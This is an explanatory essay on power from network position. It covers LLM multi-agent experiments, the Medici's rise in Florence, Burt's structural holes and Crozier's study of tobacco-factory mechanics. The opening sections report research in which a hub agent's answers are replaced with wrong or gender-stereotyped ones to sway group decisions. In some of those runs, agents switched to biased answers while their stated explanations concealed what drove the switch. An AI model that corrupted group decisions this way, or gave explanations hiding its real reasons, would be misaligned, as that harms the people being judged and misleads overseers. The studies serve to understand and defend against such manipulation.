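| Condition | HiddenBench, 8 agents: narrow | Wide | Werewolf, 6 agents: narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub gives a wrong answer | 8% | 73% | 0% | 87% |
| Same hub, with discounting | 67% | 60% | 55% | 48% |
| Hub has no fixed wrong answer | 58% | 72% | 71% | 91% |

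Widening everyone's attention raised accuracy by 65 percentage points on HiddenBench and by 87 points in Werewolf. Larger groups were no better protected against a hub that was wrong. Widening attention raised accuracy from 5% to 77% with 24 agents on HiddenBench, and from 0% to 59% with 16 agents playing Werewolf.

With narrow attention, discounting restored most of the lost accuracy on HiddenBench, bringing the 24-agent groups back up to 62%. It helped the 16-agent Werewolf groups much less. They reached only 18% when the program updated prices once per round and 24% when it kept adjusting them until attention was equal. Discounting also lowered accuracy in the small groups when attention was already wide.

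Even without the hub's false accusation, 16-agent Werewolf groups with narrow attention identified the werewolf only 16% of the time, because the agents couldn't pool clues they never read. The hub's wrong answer mattered far more in the 8-agent HiddenBench groups, where removing it raised accuracy from 8% to 58%.

The result also depends on the model and the task. When Liu and colleagues repeated the HiddenBench test with Llama-3.1-8B, groups with a wrong hub improved only from 2% to 27% as attention widened. Without the fixed wrong answer, groups did worse as attention widened, apparently because this model handled long inputs poorly. A hub also had less control in a debating task where every agent had all the information from the start and could work out the answer alone. In that task, wide attention raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%.

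A central position can also magnify an agent's strengths. In a task where each agent had to pick a different colour from its neighbours, the researchers placed two strong models among weaker ones. Groups of 16 averaged 9 clashes when the strong models had the most ties and 15 when they had the fewest. In both kinds of task, the group's outcome depended on who occupied the hub, but the hub gave either occupant more influence than a place at the edge would have.

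### Replacing agents' answers

A hub that always gives the same answer has no aims. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Corrupting Ties* by replacing the answers of one to four agents and comparing the results with an otherwise identical run. Each group had five copies of the same model, which answered yes-or-no questions about 1,000 people for each of three tasks: whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether someone will reoffend within two years, and whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

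In the star, the central agent answers first and sends its answer, with a short justification, to the four outer agents. They answer and report back, and the central agent then makes the final decision. The researchers' replacement answer was always yes for men and no for women, with a crude stereotype as the justification. For the model Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three tasks, the replacements had these effects:

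| Replaced answer | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The centre's opening answer | About 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own final decisions |
| One to three outer agents' answers | Almost none of the centre's final decisions |
| All four outer agents' answers | About 13.5% of the centre's final decisions |

So replacing one answer at the centre changed more final decisions than replacing four outer ones. Averaged over the tasks, replacing the centre's answer also had the largest effect in the star network for every other model tested. Like Qwen3-8B, two Gemma 4 models hardly reacted to one, two or three replaced outer answers. Two newer Qwen models, and Qwen3-8B when it reasoned at length before answering, reacted more as the number of replaced answers grew. But these three often gave different answers even when the researchers repeated a run without replacing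 anything, so part of the change was probably noise.

The centre had the advantage on all three tasks, but Qwen3-8B was generally least sensitive on the income task. The differences between tasks were especially clear when agents worked in a chain, where the share of changed decisions reached 15% on income, 41% on reoffending and 44% on hospital returns.

An answer can change someone's decision without making them agree with it. Qwen3-8B tended to move towards the stereotyped answer, but in chains the larger Gemma model tended to move away from it, like the contrary son in Dahl's example. In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B replacement answers assigned without regard to gender. These also changed many decisions, often more than the stereotyped answers did, but in no consistent direction with respect to gender. Even an arbitrary sentence placed in this position can therefore change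 the group's decisions, but the direction of the change depends on the sentence's content and the model reading it.

The agents' explanations were a poor guide to this influence. Chataigner and colleagues read 50 of the income cases in which Qwen3-8B had first answered correctly and then switched to the stereotyped answer. Some central agents wrote that gender should not affect the prediction but changed their answer anyway. They justified the change by saying that evidence such as education and capital gains was now insufficient for women, while accepting evidence for men that they had previously found insufficient.

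### Ties, speaking order and the final say

The centre of this star has three advantages: it reaches everyone, speaks first, and makes the final decision. Making the final decision cannot explain why 27% of the outer agents' decisions changed, because those agents answered before the centre decided anything.

Speaking first probably helps, because the outer agents had not yet formed a view when the centre's answer arrived. In another of the study's networks, all five agents were connected to one another, and each answered independently before reading the others' answers. Altering the answers of up to three of the five agents then changed few decisions. But these groups also decided by majority vote and gave every agent more sources to read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking order.

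The chain helps to separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of having more ties. Its first agent also speaks before anyone else, but only one agent reads its answer. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced that answer, about 25% of the next agent's decisions changed, close to the 27% in the star. The centre of the star was therefore hardly more persuasive to any one reader than the start of the chain, but its ties gave it four readers instead of one.

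How much the final say is worth depends on the rule for reaching a decision. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a star of seven agents 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined, and asked whether each was true or false. The six outer agents sent the hub their verdicts, and whatever the hub concluded became the group's answer. A formula combined the verdicts:

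$$s = \frac{\alpha\, p_h y_h + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_h + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

Each verdict $y$ is 1 for false and 0 for true, and $p$ is the confidence that the agent reports. The subscript $h$ marks the hub, and the sums run over the six outer agents. The group calls a claim false if $s$ is at least 0.5. The self-weight $\alpha$ determines how much the hub's own verdict counts. If all the agents are equally confident, one can work out how many outer agents have to disagree with the hub to overrule it:

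| Self-weight | Needed to overrule the hub | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hub's verdict doesn't count | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 6 | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 5 of 6 | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| 1 | Nobody can overrule it | 75% | 77% | 78% |

The last three columns show how often the group was right when all seven agents used the named model. Accuracy peaked at a self-weight of 0.75 for all three models. The hub had read the others' verdicts and reasons before giving its own, so its verdict may have been better informed than theirs. Accuracy fell at a self-weight of 1, when the outer agents lost their remaining votes. Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below 9 points, so the evidence is stronger for the rise of 13 or 14 points from 0 to 0.75 than for the fall of 2 to 5 points from 0.75 to 1.

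A star isn't clearly better or worse than a group without a hub. At the same self-weight of 0.75, groups in which everyone was connected to everyone else scored 78%, 85% and 83%, within a few points of the star. These groups took more than three rounds of discussion on average to agree, while the star decided in one.

Han and colleagues also varied which model was at the hub. A mixed group of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o at the hub and 77% with GPT-3.5 there. In a group of large and small Llama models, accuracy was 80% with the large model at the hub and 76% with the small one. The researchers concluded that the hub's ability matters more than that of the outer agents, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are small and one branch of outer agents always used the same model as the hub, so changing the hub also changed the branches.

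They also found that the hub agreed more often with the branch that shared its model. With GPT-4o at the hub, for example, agreement was 87% with the GPT-4o branch and 74% with the GPT-3.5 branch. They took this as a sign that the hub favours reasoning that resembles its own. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would agree more often even without reading each other's answers.

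The hub has the same six ties in every row of the table, but as its self-weight rises from 0 to 1, its own view goes from having no effect on the final answer to determining it entirely. The hub's power over the final answer therefore comes from the formula, and a designer could give an outer agent the same power by letting that agent decide.

In HiddenBench, by contrast, the hub had only one vote, and the group's answer was the one all the agents agreed on or, failing that, the majority's. The hub could prevail only by influencing the others. That influence depended on a rule about which sources to favour, as well as on the hub's ties. In a separate estimation task, Liu and colleagues gave 12 agents a central leader with a wrong answer. With narrow attention, the group's error was about 42 whenever the program favoured central sources, and 5.5 when it ignored centrality. In Strange's terms,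 the person who writes such a rule has structural power, while the hub only has the position that the rule makes valuable.

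## The Medici in Florence: a family that linked groups with no other link

The leading families of fifteenth-century Florence formed their own ties, mostly through marriage and business, whereas researchers had set the ties and the rules in the communication experiments. The Medici, a family of bankers, ended up in a position much like the hub of a star network. In September 1434 the faction that had dominated the city since 1382 tried to seize its government by force and failed. Within weeks Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, returned from exile, and he dominated Florence until his death thirty years later.

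Cosimo de' Medici had power in Florence but rarely held office. Over his life he served three two-month terms as head of the government, spent one year as an official handling the city's loans, and sat on a few commissions. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) traced his power to the pattern of ties around his family.

### Two parties that looked alike

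Historians call the two sides the Mediceans and the oligarchs, led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi. People at the time believed that the oligarchs were rich old families defending their privileges and that the Medici were the champions of the "new men", merchant families that had only recently gained the right to hold office.

Padgett and Ansell compared this belief with records of taxes and office-holding for 215 families, which they took to be the city's political elite. A family here means everyone with the same surname, often nine or more households. They measured a family's social rank by the year in which it first had a member on the Priorate, the governing council. Leaving out six families that split evenly between the parties, the records look like this:

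| | Oligarchs | Mediceans | Neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 41 | 42 | 126 |
| Median wealth in 1427 (florins) | 21,053 | 20,874 | 9,052 |
| Median year of first council seat | 1289 | 1318–19 | 1349 |
| First council seat after 1342 | 7 | 16 | 64 |
| Living in the Medici's home quarter, San Giovanni | 11 | 21 | 27 |

The two parties did not differ much in wealth. Their medians were less than 200 florins apart, and both included very rich families and modest ones. As far as the patchy records for 1403 show, the Mediceans had not been rising faster than their opponents either.

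The result for social rank is mixed. The oligarchs' families were older on the whole, but mainly because they included so few new men. The Medici also had many patricians (members of the older families) among their supporters, and their supporters had held office for longer than the neutrals had.

The year of a family's first council seat is a crude measure, though. It classes the Medici as an old patrician family because one of them sat on the council in 1291. But *MEDICI, Giovanni di Bicci de’* (Terenzi, 2016), a biographical article on Cosimo's father, reports that even the family's main branches ranked below the city's elite in the fourteenth century, and that its humblest members lived like minor artisans and wage earners.

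Padgett and Ansell also found no statistically significant difference in where the two parties lived, but this finding is less convincing. Half the Medicean families lived in San Giovanni, compared with about a quarter of the oligarchs, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 8 times in 100. With some forty families on each side, a result that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance is weak evidence that neighbourhood made no difference.

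### Followers with no other way in

To identify ties between families, Padgett and Ansell relied on *The Rise of the Medici*, a 1978 book by the historian Dale Kent, which describes at least one marriage or business tie for 92 of the 215 families. They recorded 539 ties of nine kinds, including marriages, partnerships, loans and friendships. The 92 families were more active in the conflict than the elite as a whole, so the data can show which side a family took but not why so many families took neither.

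Padgett and Ansell then sorted the families into groups using only marriages and business ties. They left out patronage and friendship because these might have been little more than party membership. Two families went into the same group if they had similar ties to the same outsiders, even if they had no tie to each other. On the resulting map, one zone contained the Medici and 28 other families, which had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici.

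Of the 29 families in this zone, 26 sided with the Medici, two were divided, one was neutral and none sided with the oligarchs. The Medici party's share was 93% if divided families count in proportion to their members' choices. Outside the zone, only four of 63 families sided with the Medici.

The 93% figure is probably a little too high. Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, so families with close ties to them were more likely to be listed. Padgett and Ansell also count the Guicciardini as Medicean, although they mention in a footnote that the family split. But these problems can't explain the whole pattern. Kent identified the oligarchs from a different source, the lists of people the Medici later exiled, and no family in the zone sided as a whole with the oligarchs.

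The two parties also differed in their internal ties. Freeman's centralisation score takes the most central node's lead over the others in betweenness and compares it with the lead it would have in a star. A star scores 1, a ring scores 0, and the line of five people from the earlier examples scores 0.42. The Florentine parties had these scores:

| Ties within each party | Mediceans | Oligarchs |
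|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.362 | 0.184 |
| Business, including personal loans | 0.429 | 0.198 |

Most Medici supporters had a tie to the Medici and few ties to one another. They also had few alternatives in the marriage market. The families that the Medici had married into had married into a median of two other families, while the medians for the marriage partners of two comparable sets of leading oligarchs were 4.5 and 6.5. The contrast was much weaker in business, where the median was 3.5 for the Medici's partners and 3 and 5 for the oligarchs'. So the case that followers depended on the Medici because they lacked alternatives, as Emerson's theory holds, is stronger for the in-laws than for the business partners.

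### Marriage in one place, business in another

Within their own party, the Medici married into only one of the families they did business with, the Tornabuoni. The two sets of leading oligarchs had married into about 40% of the families they did business with.

The Medici also married and did business in different parts of the city. In San Giovanni, their home quarter, they had 14% of their marriages but 59% of their business ties. A group of four top oligarch families had 36% of their marriages and 31% of their business ties within their home quarters. The Medici's in-laws were mostly wealthy patricians from other quarters, while many of their business partners were new men from nearby streets.

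This separation helps explain why the star lasted. The followers would have depended less on the Medici if they had joined forces. But the patricians despised the new men and would have lost status by marrying them, and the two groups seldom met because they lived in different quarters. A new man with a grievance against the Medici would have had to confide in a patrician he hardly knew and had no reason to trust.

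The new men had few other potential patrons, because the leading oligarchs avoided them in business as well as in marriage. Of the new men who had business ties with the Medici, 90% became active supporters, while those without such ties showed no special enthusiasm for the party. The Medici therefore gained their reputation as champions of the new men with little effort, by dealing with a few of them when other great families would not.

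### The showdown

Padgett and Ansell date the showdown to 26 September 1433, but the year must be 1434. They write that Cosimo was in exile in Venice that day, and according to Machiavelli's *History of Florence*, he was not sentenced to exile until 3 October 1433. Machiavelli places the rising almost a year after the sentence, after the lottery that filled the government every two months had chosen a head of government and eight colleagues who all favoured Cosimo.

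In their account, Rinaldo told his supporters to bring armed men to a square near the palace where the government sat. Only some came. They saw who was missing and consulted one another, and each time Rinaldo sent for more men, others changed their minds and left. The oligarchs had several families of equal standing, each with a plausible claim to lead and in-laws to consult, so their many ties pulled them in different directions. Most Medici supporters had only the Medici to follow. They went quickly to defend the palace although Cosimo and his brother were away, perhaps because the brothers had secretly sent instructions.

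Machiavelli's account supports the first half of this story better than the second. Palla Strozzi, whose family was the richest in the city, gathered a large force but kept it at home, and eventually rode to the square unarmed with two men on foot. Giovanni Guicciardini also stayed at home, saying he could help most by stopping his own brother from going to defend the palace. Padgett and Ansell describe this kind of cross-pressure. Ridolfo Peruzzi came with his men, but went over to the government after hearing that it had no plans to recall Cosimo.

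But Machiavelli also writes that the government was at first abandoned and had nobody to advise it, and that help arrived because Rinaldo waited too long. The pope, then living in Florence, persuaded Rinaldo to disarm, while the government secretly brought in infantry from the mountains of Pistoia. Machiavelli was writing nearly a century later and may have got details wrong. If he was right, though, the oligarchs' hesitation mattered more than the speed of the Medici party, and the Medici owed much to the pope and to luck in the drawing of names for office.

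### A position that nobody designed

According to Padgett and Ansell, the oligarchs created most of this network themselves. In 1378 the city's wool workers revolted and, with the artisans, briefly took over the state. When the patrician elite regained control in 1382, it refused to marry into patrician families that had collaborated with the rebels, including the Medici. The elite also used marriage to win over families that might have joined either side. The Rondinelli, for instance, had been allies of the Medici in San Giovanni, but marriages with the Strozzi and another leading family turned them into firm oligarchs.

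The outcast patricians could marry beneath their rank or marry other outcasts elsewhere in the city. The Medici married outcasts from elsewhere, and in Padgett and Ansell's data they made no marriages in their own quarter between 1395 and 1420.

Meanwhile, the family slowly regained some respectability. In 1393 one of its leaders, Vieri de' Medici, calmed a crowd that wanted him to lead a revolt, and Cosimo's father, Giovanni, later stayed out of politics as far as he could. In the 1420s the oligarchs relented enough to arrange several marriages with the Medici. This made the Medici the only major family with ties to both the outcasts and the ruling circle.

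The new men joined last. Wars between 1424 and 1433 brought taxes high enough to ruin families, and because neighbours assessed one another's taxes, everyone needed friends nearby. The new men first organised through religious confraternities. After the oligarchs abolished these, the new men had to ask local patricians for protection. Most patricians had in-laws who expected them to refuse, but the Medici were free to accept.

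This history fits the evidence, but parts of it are still conjecture. For example, Kent's book gives exact dates for only 53 of 162 marriages, and Padgett and Ansell estimated the decade for 84 more.

### Robust action

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's style of control "robust action." He rarely spoke in public, explained little and committed himself to almost nothing. When people came to him with passionate requests, he typically promised to look into the matter. After 1434, he mostly seemed to be responding to what other people wanted, yet the results kept serving his interests.

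This works only if a single act can plausibly mean different things to different people. When the Medici helped a new man, he could see them as champions of his class, while their patrician in-laws could see the help as a tactical concession by one of their own. Both groups had evidence for their view, and they had so little contact that they rarely compared interpretations. Florentines were used to looking for selfish motives behind vague words, so the ambiguity was credible only because the party's membership was itself contradictory.

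The idea came partly from the sociologist Eric Leifer's research on chess. Healy's *Robust Action* summarises the research as finding that the best players kept their own options open while reducing their opponents', rather than seeing further ahead. Similarly, in Florence, Medici supporters held enough offices to block the oligarchs' legislation while taxes were depleting the oligarchs' fortunes. This forced the oligarchs to act. They exiled Cosimo and then took up arms, and each step made them look more self-interested. Cosimo lent the city large sums at above-average interest during the wars, and came to look like its financial saviour.

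Padgett and Ansell make two stronger claims about Cosimo's aims: that the party formed around him before he understood what he could do with it, and that goals belong to roles rather than persons. Cosimo wanted profit as a banker, prestige as the head of a family, and power as a political leader, but he had no overall goal by which to rank these. Once he was in the right position, they argue, success in all three roles came to him without effort.

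### Was there a plan?

The first claim convincingly explains how the network began. Cosimo was born in 1389, so he could hardly have planned the marriages that isolated his family in the 1390s. But even though nobody planned the network, there is good evidence that the Medici used it strategically well before the takeover.

- The first signs that they were coordinating the manipulation of elections date from 1427.
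- All four of their marriages between 1430 and 1434 were into Santo Spirito, a quarter that the oligarchs had neglected.
- Before his exile, Cosimo moved much of his wealth out of the city and used it to win support in Venice.
- As a prisoner in 1433, according to Machiavelli, he had a thousand ducats delivered to the head of the government, who then became kinder. Cosimo was banished, although Rinaldo had wanted him dead.

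Cosimo's silence also doesn't show that he had no overall goal. Padgett and Ansell quote the bookseller Vespasiano da Bisticci, who wrote that when Cosimo wanted something, he made it look as if somebody else had started it. Vespasiano is describing a man who hid a goal. Robust action would look much the same to the people around Cosimo whether he was hiding a goal or had none, and the surviving documents mostly record what those people saw.

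Cosimo's intentions are easier to see after 1434. Ricciardelli's *La repressione del dissenso a Firenze nell’età di Cosimo de’ Medici* (2015) describes how the regime controlled the appointment of the officials who hand-picked the government. The regime also kept a register of its opponents and confined them to places outside the city without trial, for openly political reasons. The historian Nicolai Rubinstein had already described the electoral controls in detail. A review in Australian Book Review noted that Rubinstein's work showed how the Medici kept their ascendancy, while Kent's showed how they first achieved it. Before 1434 the Medici benefited from their position in the network, but afterwards they could also change the rules, which is closer to what Strange called structural power.

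### Money and favours

Padgett and Ansell reject the simpler explanation that Cosimo bought Florence. The Medici had about 200,000 florins in 1427, second only to the Strozzi, who had nearly 300,000. But they point out that the Alberti had also been the pope's main bankers and were still exiled. They add that the Medici bank was useless for building a party, since many of its partners and employees came from the oligarchs' side.

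The Alberti's fate shows that money was not enough, but the Medici still needed it for their loans to the city and to individuals, and for the payment that may have saved Cosimo's life. In Padgett and Ansell's data, the Medici were involved in 25 of the 89 personal loans and 21 of the 36 patronage ties. Historians who stress patronage could reasonably cite these numbers. Padgett and Ansell answer that elite families did favours for one another regardless of party, so patronage did not hold the parties together. The Medici's share may also be large partly because Kent's book is about them.

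Padgett's later work makes it harder to treat money and connections as rival explanations of the Medici's position, because some of their wealth resulted from that position. In *Economic Credit in Renaissance Florence*, Padgett and McLean (2009) used the 1427 tax returns to reconstruct who owed money to whom. Merchant banks typically owed about five times their start-up capital. The Rome branch of Cosimo's bank had the largest outstanding debt of any Florentine company and no start-up capital. Other firms gave it credit because of the family's name and connections.

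Padgett and Ansell assumed that families chose business partners mainly to make money, which is why they used business ties to predict party membership. But Padgett and McLean later found that credit between companies closely followed family, neighbourhood and political ties, especially among merchant banks, so some business ties may predict a family's party because political allies chose to do business together.

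### Burt's account of brokers

The best-known general theory of brokers is by the American sociologist Ronald Burt, who published *Structural Holes* in 1992. A structural hole is a gap between two people or groups that a third party can bridge. The broker hears things earlier than others do, because the two sides know different things, and can also play one side off against the other. Burt measured the lack of such opportunities by a score called constraint:

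$$C_i = \sum_j \Big(p_{ij} + \sum_q p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s time and energy that goes to contact $j$. The inner sum adds $i$'s indirect investment in $j$ through each mutual contact $q$. Suppose a person at the centre of a five-person star treats everyone equally. Each share is 1/4 and there are no mutual contacts, so the centre's constraint is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. If the four outer people all form equally strong ties with one another, each term before squaring grows to 1/4 + 3/16, and the centre's constraint rises to 0.77.

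The Medici had many structural holes around them, but they differed from the brokers usually studied in management research. An employee who brings an idea from one department to another benefits by connecting them, and may lose the advantage once the departments talk directly. The Medici benefited from keeping their followers apart, and their advantage lasted because patricians and new men had their own reasons to avoid each other. Padgett and Ansell suspect that, in general, a broker can keep a monopoly only between groups that have strong identities and strongly dislike one another.

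Burt also treated the opportunity and the motivation to act as a broker as practically the same thing, because people who want to be brokers build networks with many holes, and people surrounded by holes learn to exploit them. This is a sensible assumption for studying careers, but with it we can't tell how much of a broker's success comes from position and how much from ambition. The Medici help separate the two because their enemies did much to put them in their position, and because two men with different ambitions held it in turn.

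### Father and son

Giovanni de' Medici led the family until he died in 1429. By then it had its bank, most of its marriages and a growing number of new men seeking its help. Padgett and Ansell quote Machiavelli's story of how Rinaldo asked Giovanni in 1426 to join a campaign to take political rights away from new men. Giovanni refused, saying he was against factions of any kind. The refusal increased his reputation, but some of his followers, including Cosimo, complained that he was too passive and urged him to do more.

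Giovanni and his son Cosimo shared a bank, a family and neighbours but wanted different things, which counts against the claim that goals come with roles. The difference also allows a rough test of whether the family's power depended on the goals of whoever led it. People turned to Giovanni for protection although he didn't want to lead a party, because they had nobody else to ask. That part of the family's power did not depend on his aims. He left most of it unused, and the family gained control of the city only under Cosimo, who had other aims.

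The comparison between Giovanni and Cosimo is imperfect because the wars grew more ruinous after Giovanni's death, and by 1433 the oligarchs had left Cosimo little choice except exile or power. Even a cautious man might have fought back. Still, Giovanni's career shows that the Medici could attract a following without seeking one, and that having it did not commit them to taking over the state.

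## Maintenance workers in French tobacco factories: power from being hard to replace

The mechanics who repaired machines in France's state tobacco factories in the 1950s had no formal authority over anyone, yet production workers deferred to them and managers hesitated to discipline them. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier traced their power to machine breakdowns, the one important event that the factories' rules could not settle in advance. Crozier called the employer only the Industrial Monopoly, but *Michel Crozier's Long March*, a history of the book's origins, identifies it as Seita, the public tobacco monopoly.

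### The one event nobody could schedule

The monopoly ran thirty similar factories. Head office set their production targets. Jobs were assigned by seniority, and workers took competitive examinations to move up to a higher category. Factory directors could not hire or dismiss anyone. Foremen could therefore do little to reward or threaten the workers, who treated them with friendly indifference.

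Machines broke down often, partly because the raw material varied so much. The rules set out what happened after a breakdown, but could not determine when one would occur or how long the repair would take. If a machine was stopped for more than an hour and a half, its operators had to work harder later to make up the lost output. If the repair took longer still, the factory gave them odd jobs at lower pay, or moved people between posts by seniority, which broke up teams and started quarrels.

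Only the mechanics could repair the machines. In two of the three factories where Crozier surveyed the workers, each mechanic looked after three machines, so an operator whose machine had stopped needed one particular mechanic. In Emerson's terms, the operators depended on the mechanics because they had a large stake in quick repairs and could not get them elsewhere.

### Deference and resentment

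Mechanics and production workers reported to different bosses and officially had no dealings with each other. In practice, nearly half the mechanics said they often gave the operators advice, and many saw the operators as careless subordinates. When Crozier asked 92 production workers whether the mechanics repaired machines as fast as they could, 33% said yes, 55% said it depended on the mechanic, and 12% said no.

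The answers also depended on how closely people worked with a mechanic. In two of the factories, Crozier compared the machine operators, who dealt with the mechanics all the time, with the workers who loaded the machines or collected the product, who never did:

| Do the mechanics do what they can? | Yes | Some don't try very hard | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Loaders and collectors | 25% | 50% | 25% |

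Crozier thought the operators complained less because they depended more on the mechanics' goodwill. The operators may instead have known the mechanics better and liked them more. But they also complained more than the others about their workload and about the technical service in general, which suggests that they were unhappy and chose safer targets. The comparison covers only 58 people, and the survey recorded opinions, not repair times, so it is better evidence that workers felt dependent than that mechanics deliberately kept them waiting.

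The foremen ranked about as high as the mechanics but usually lost disputes with them. Fewer than half of the foremen said they would join the monopoly again, compared with about three quarters of the mechanics and production workers.

One new foreman had learned a lot about machinery in private industry. When an important piece of equipment failed, a mechanic said the fault was serious and production would have to stop. The foreman inspected the equipment himself and found a smaller fault, caused by bad maintenance. He demanded that the mechanic be punished. The technical engineer, who ran maintenance, told him such matters were none of a foreman's business. The director thanked him warmly for his zeal and advised him to forget the incident.

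The director later told Crozier that punishing the mechanic would have made the whole maintenance service strike, and that head office would probably not have supported the punishment. The foreman could repair one machine, but the factory couldn't run without the maintenance service. He left the monopoly soon afterwards.

### Staying hard to replace

Crozier's researchers found no written instructions for adjusting, maintaining or repairing the machines in any of the three factories, although head office had manuals. The mechanics had got the plans and instructions out of the workshops. They also adjusted each machine individually, so even someone with a manual would have lacked much of what they knew. They passed this knowledge on only to new mechanics, and never explained a repair to an operator or a foreman. The only offence they would not forgive was an operator trying to adjust her own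 machine.

This secrecy also had drawbacks for the mechanics. Newcomers needed years to learn the trade from their colleagues, and for some time those who had worked elsewhere in industry liked the job less than the older men did.

Besides breakdowns, the mechanics had the advantage of being skilled men in a workforce made up mostly of less skilled women, and they led the local union branches. Production workers believed that they owed their seniority rights to a common front with the mechanics, and knew that a strike without them would probably fail. A few mechanics occasionally tried to set up a separate union. These attempts never lasted, but they alarmed the production workers. Crozier doubted that the difference in sex explained much, because the male loaders felt the same way about the mechanics as the women who collected the product. The union's role is harder to discount, because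 it gave production workers a second reason to put up with the mechanics.

The mechanics' power also had limits. They did competent work whenever someone called them, and the resentment around them discouraged them from asking for too much. After long resistance, head office got them to look after three machines each instead of two, because everyone knew they had time to spare.

### The same quarrel among the managers

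The technical engineer ranked below the assistant director, who ran production and had usually trained at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school. But the assistant director knew too little about the machines to check the engineer's work, and could hardly change anything in production without the engineer's help. In 16 of the 20 management teams that Crozier studied closely, the technical engineer was in acute conflict with the assistant director, or with the director where there was no assistant.

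These 20 teams are some of Crozier's best evidence that the position mattered, because the same pattern appeared with different people. The engineers worked all over France and many had met only two or three of their counterparts, yet they described their situation in very similar ways. They took pride in their work, resented the Polytechnique graduates and insisted that maintenance could not be reduced to rules. Crozier admitted he couldn't tell how much the job had shaped them and how much it had attracted people who were already like this.

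### A theory for whole departments

Crozier's explanation reached other researchers before his book did. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that he learned of it from a footnote in an American textbook about a forthcoming French book that would link power to the control of uncertainty. He was about to set up a research team in Alberta and proposed that it develop and test the idea.

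Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, applied it to departments rather than individuals. They argued that a department's power depends on three conditions:

- **Coping with uncertainty.** A department gains power by dealing with uncertainty on behalf of others. Merely facing uncertainty isn't enough. A sales department with wildly fluctuating orders gains power if it can steady them, so that the factory can plan its production.
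- **Centrality.** A department is central if its work is connected with that of many other departments, and if the organisation's output would suffer quickly and badly without it. This differs from betweenness, because a mechanic can be essential to production while passing on hardly any messages.
- **Substitutability.** A department has less power if someone else could do its work.

The mechanics met all three conditions. The foremen's work, which included distributing materials and keeping records, was also necessary, but it was predictable and involved little knowledge that others lacked. If the factory had been able to call in an outside repair firm, the mechanics would have lost much of their power, even if they still dealt with breakdowns and production still stopped without them.

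The theory extends Emerson's principle to departments by specifying what makes one depend on another. It gives no formula for combining the conditions, so it can't predict, for example, whether a fairly central but easily replaced department will have more power than a marginal but irreplaceable one.

*Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) tested the theory on 28 departments in seven companies in Canada and the United States. According to Hickson, the team chose small breweries and packaging factories because they all had the same easily understood departments: engineering, marketing, production and accounting. Coping with uncertainty was the most important condition for a department's power, followed in order by how quickly the company's output would suffer without the department, how hard the department was to replace, and how many other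 departments its work was connected with.

These results fit Crozier's case well, but they come from only seven companies, and comparing departments at one time cannot show whether a department's position came before its power. A department that is already powerful may be able to claim the most important problems, or to stop the company from training anyone else to solve them. The mechanics did something similar when they kept repair manuals out of the workshops.

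Later support for the theory was weaker. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg doubted that the theory had overcome the objection that earlier models of its type neglected how power works inside organisations. The tobacco factories give some reason to share this doubt. A long breakdown hurt the operators because the monopoly's rules required them to catch up on lost output or take worse-paid work. If they had received their normal wage until the machine was running again, they would have had much less to fear from a slow mechanic. The three conditions explain who gains from a given set of rules, but not who wrote the rules or why.

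### Power at the bottom of the hierarchy

Hickson's team also drew on the American sociologist David Mechanic, who argued in 1962 that people at the bottom of an organisation gain power over those above them by controlling access to information, people or equipment that their superiors need. In one of his examples, doctors at a mental hospital left much of the ward management and paperwork to the attendants. This saved the doctors time, but it let the attendants obstruct reforms they disliked by withdrawing their help.

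Crozier found a similar case in a French provincial administration. Its experts made decisions that required considerable technical knowledge, but those decisions had gradually become routine. A clerk with a much simpler job dealt with the public, whose reactions were unpredictable and could damage the administration's reputation. The clerk had more bargaining power than the experts, who tended to give way. Difficult work therefore doesn't necessarily bring power if everyone can predict the result.

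In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book, Crozier adds that such power grows "in direct ratio to its rarity". When an organisation brings more of its work under rules, fewer uncertainties remain, and the people who handle them gain influence. Rules meant to stop anyone from having personal power over others can therefore increase the power of a few people whom nobody intended to favour.

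### When the uncertainty moves

If the mechanics' power came from the uncertainty of breakdowns, a new and more important uncertainty should have shifted power to someone else. Crozier found signs of this when the monopoly rebuilt a factory. The main unknowns were where the machines would go and who would work at them, and the director and assistant director decided both. Crozier knew of only two complete reorganisations, and in both the assistant director had more power than the technical engineer. Smaller alterations also shifted power slightly toward the assistant director.

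These two factories help to separate the effects of position from those of personality, though two cases can't establish a general rule. Nothing suggests that these engineers had wanted power less than the others before the rebuilding began. The managers seem to have understood what rebuilding offered them. Three quarters of the directors put construction and plans for the factory's development first when they described their job, and their critics accused them of a mania for building.

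Crozier argued that experts can also lose power when they understand a problem well enough to write down a procedure, because less expert people can then use it. In a private company, an ambitious technical engineer might have accepted this loss in exchange for promotion to director. In the monopoly, engineers could not become directors, so they would have lost their influence by making repairs routine and gained little in return.

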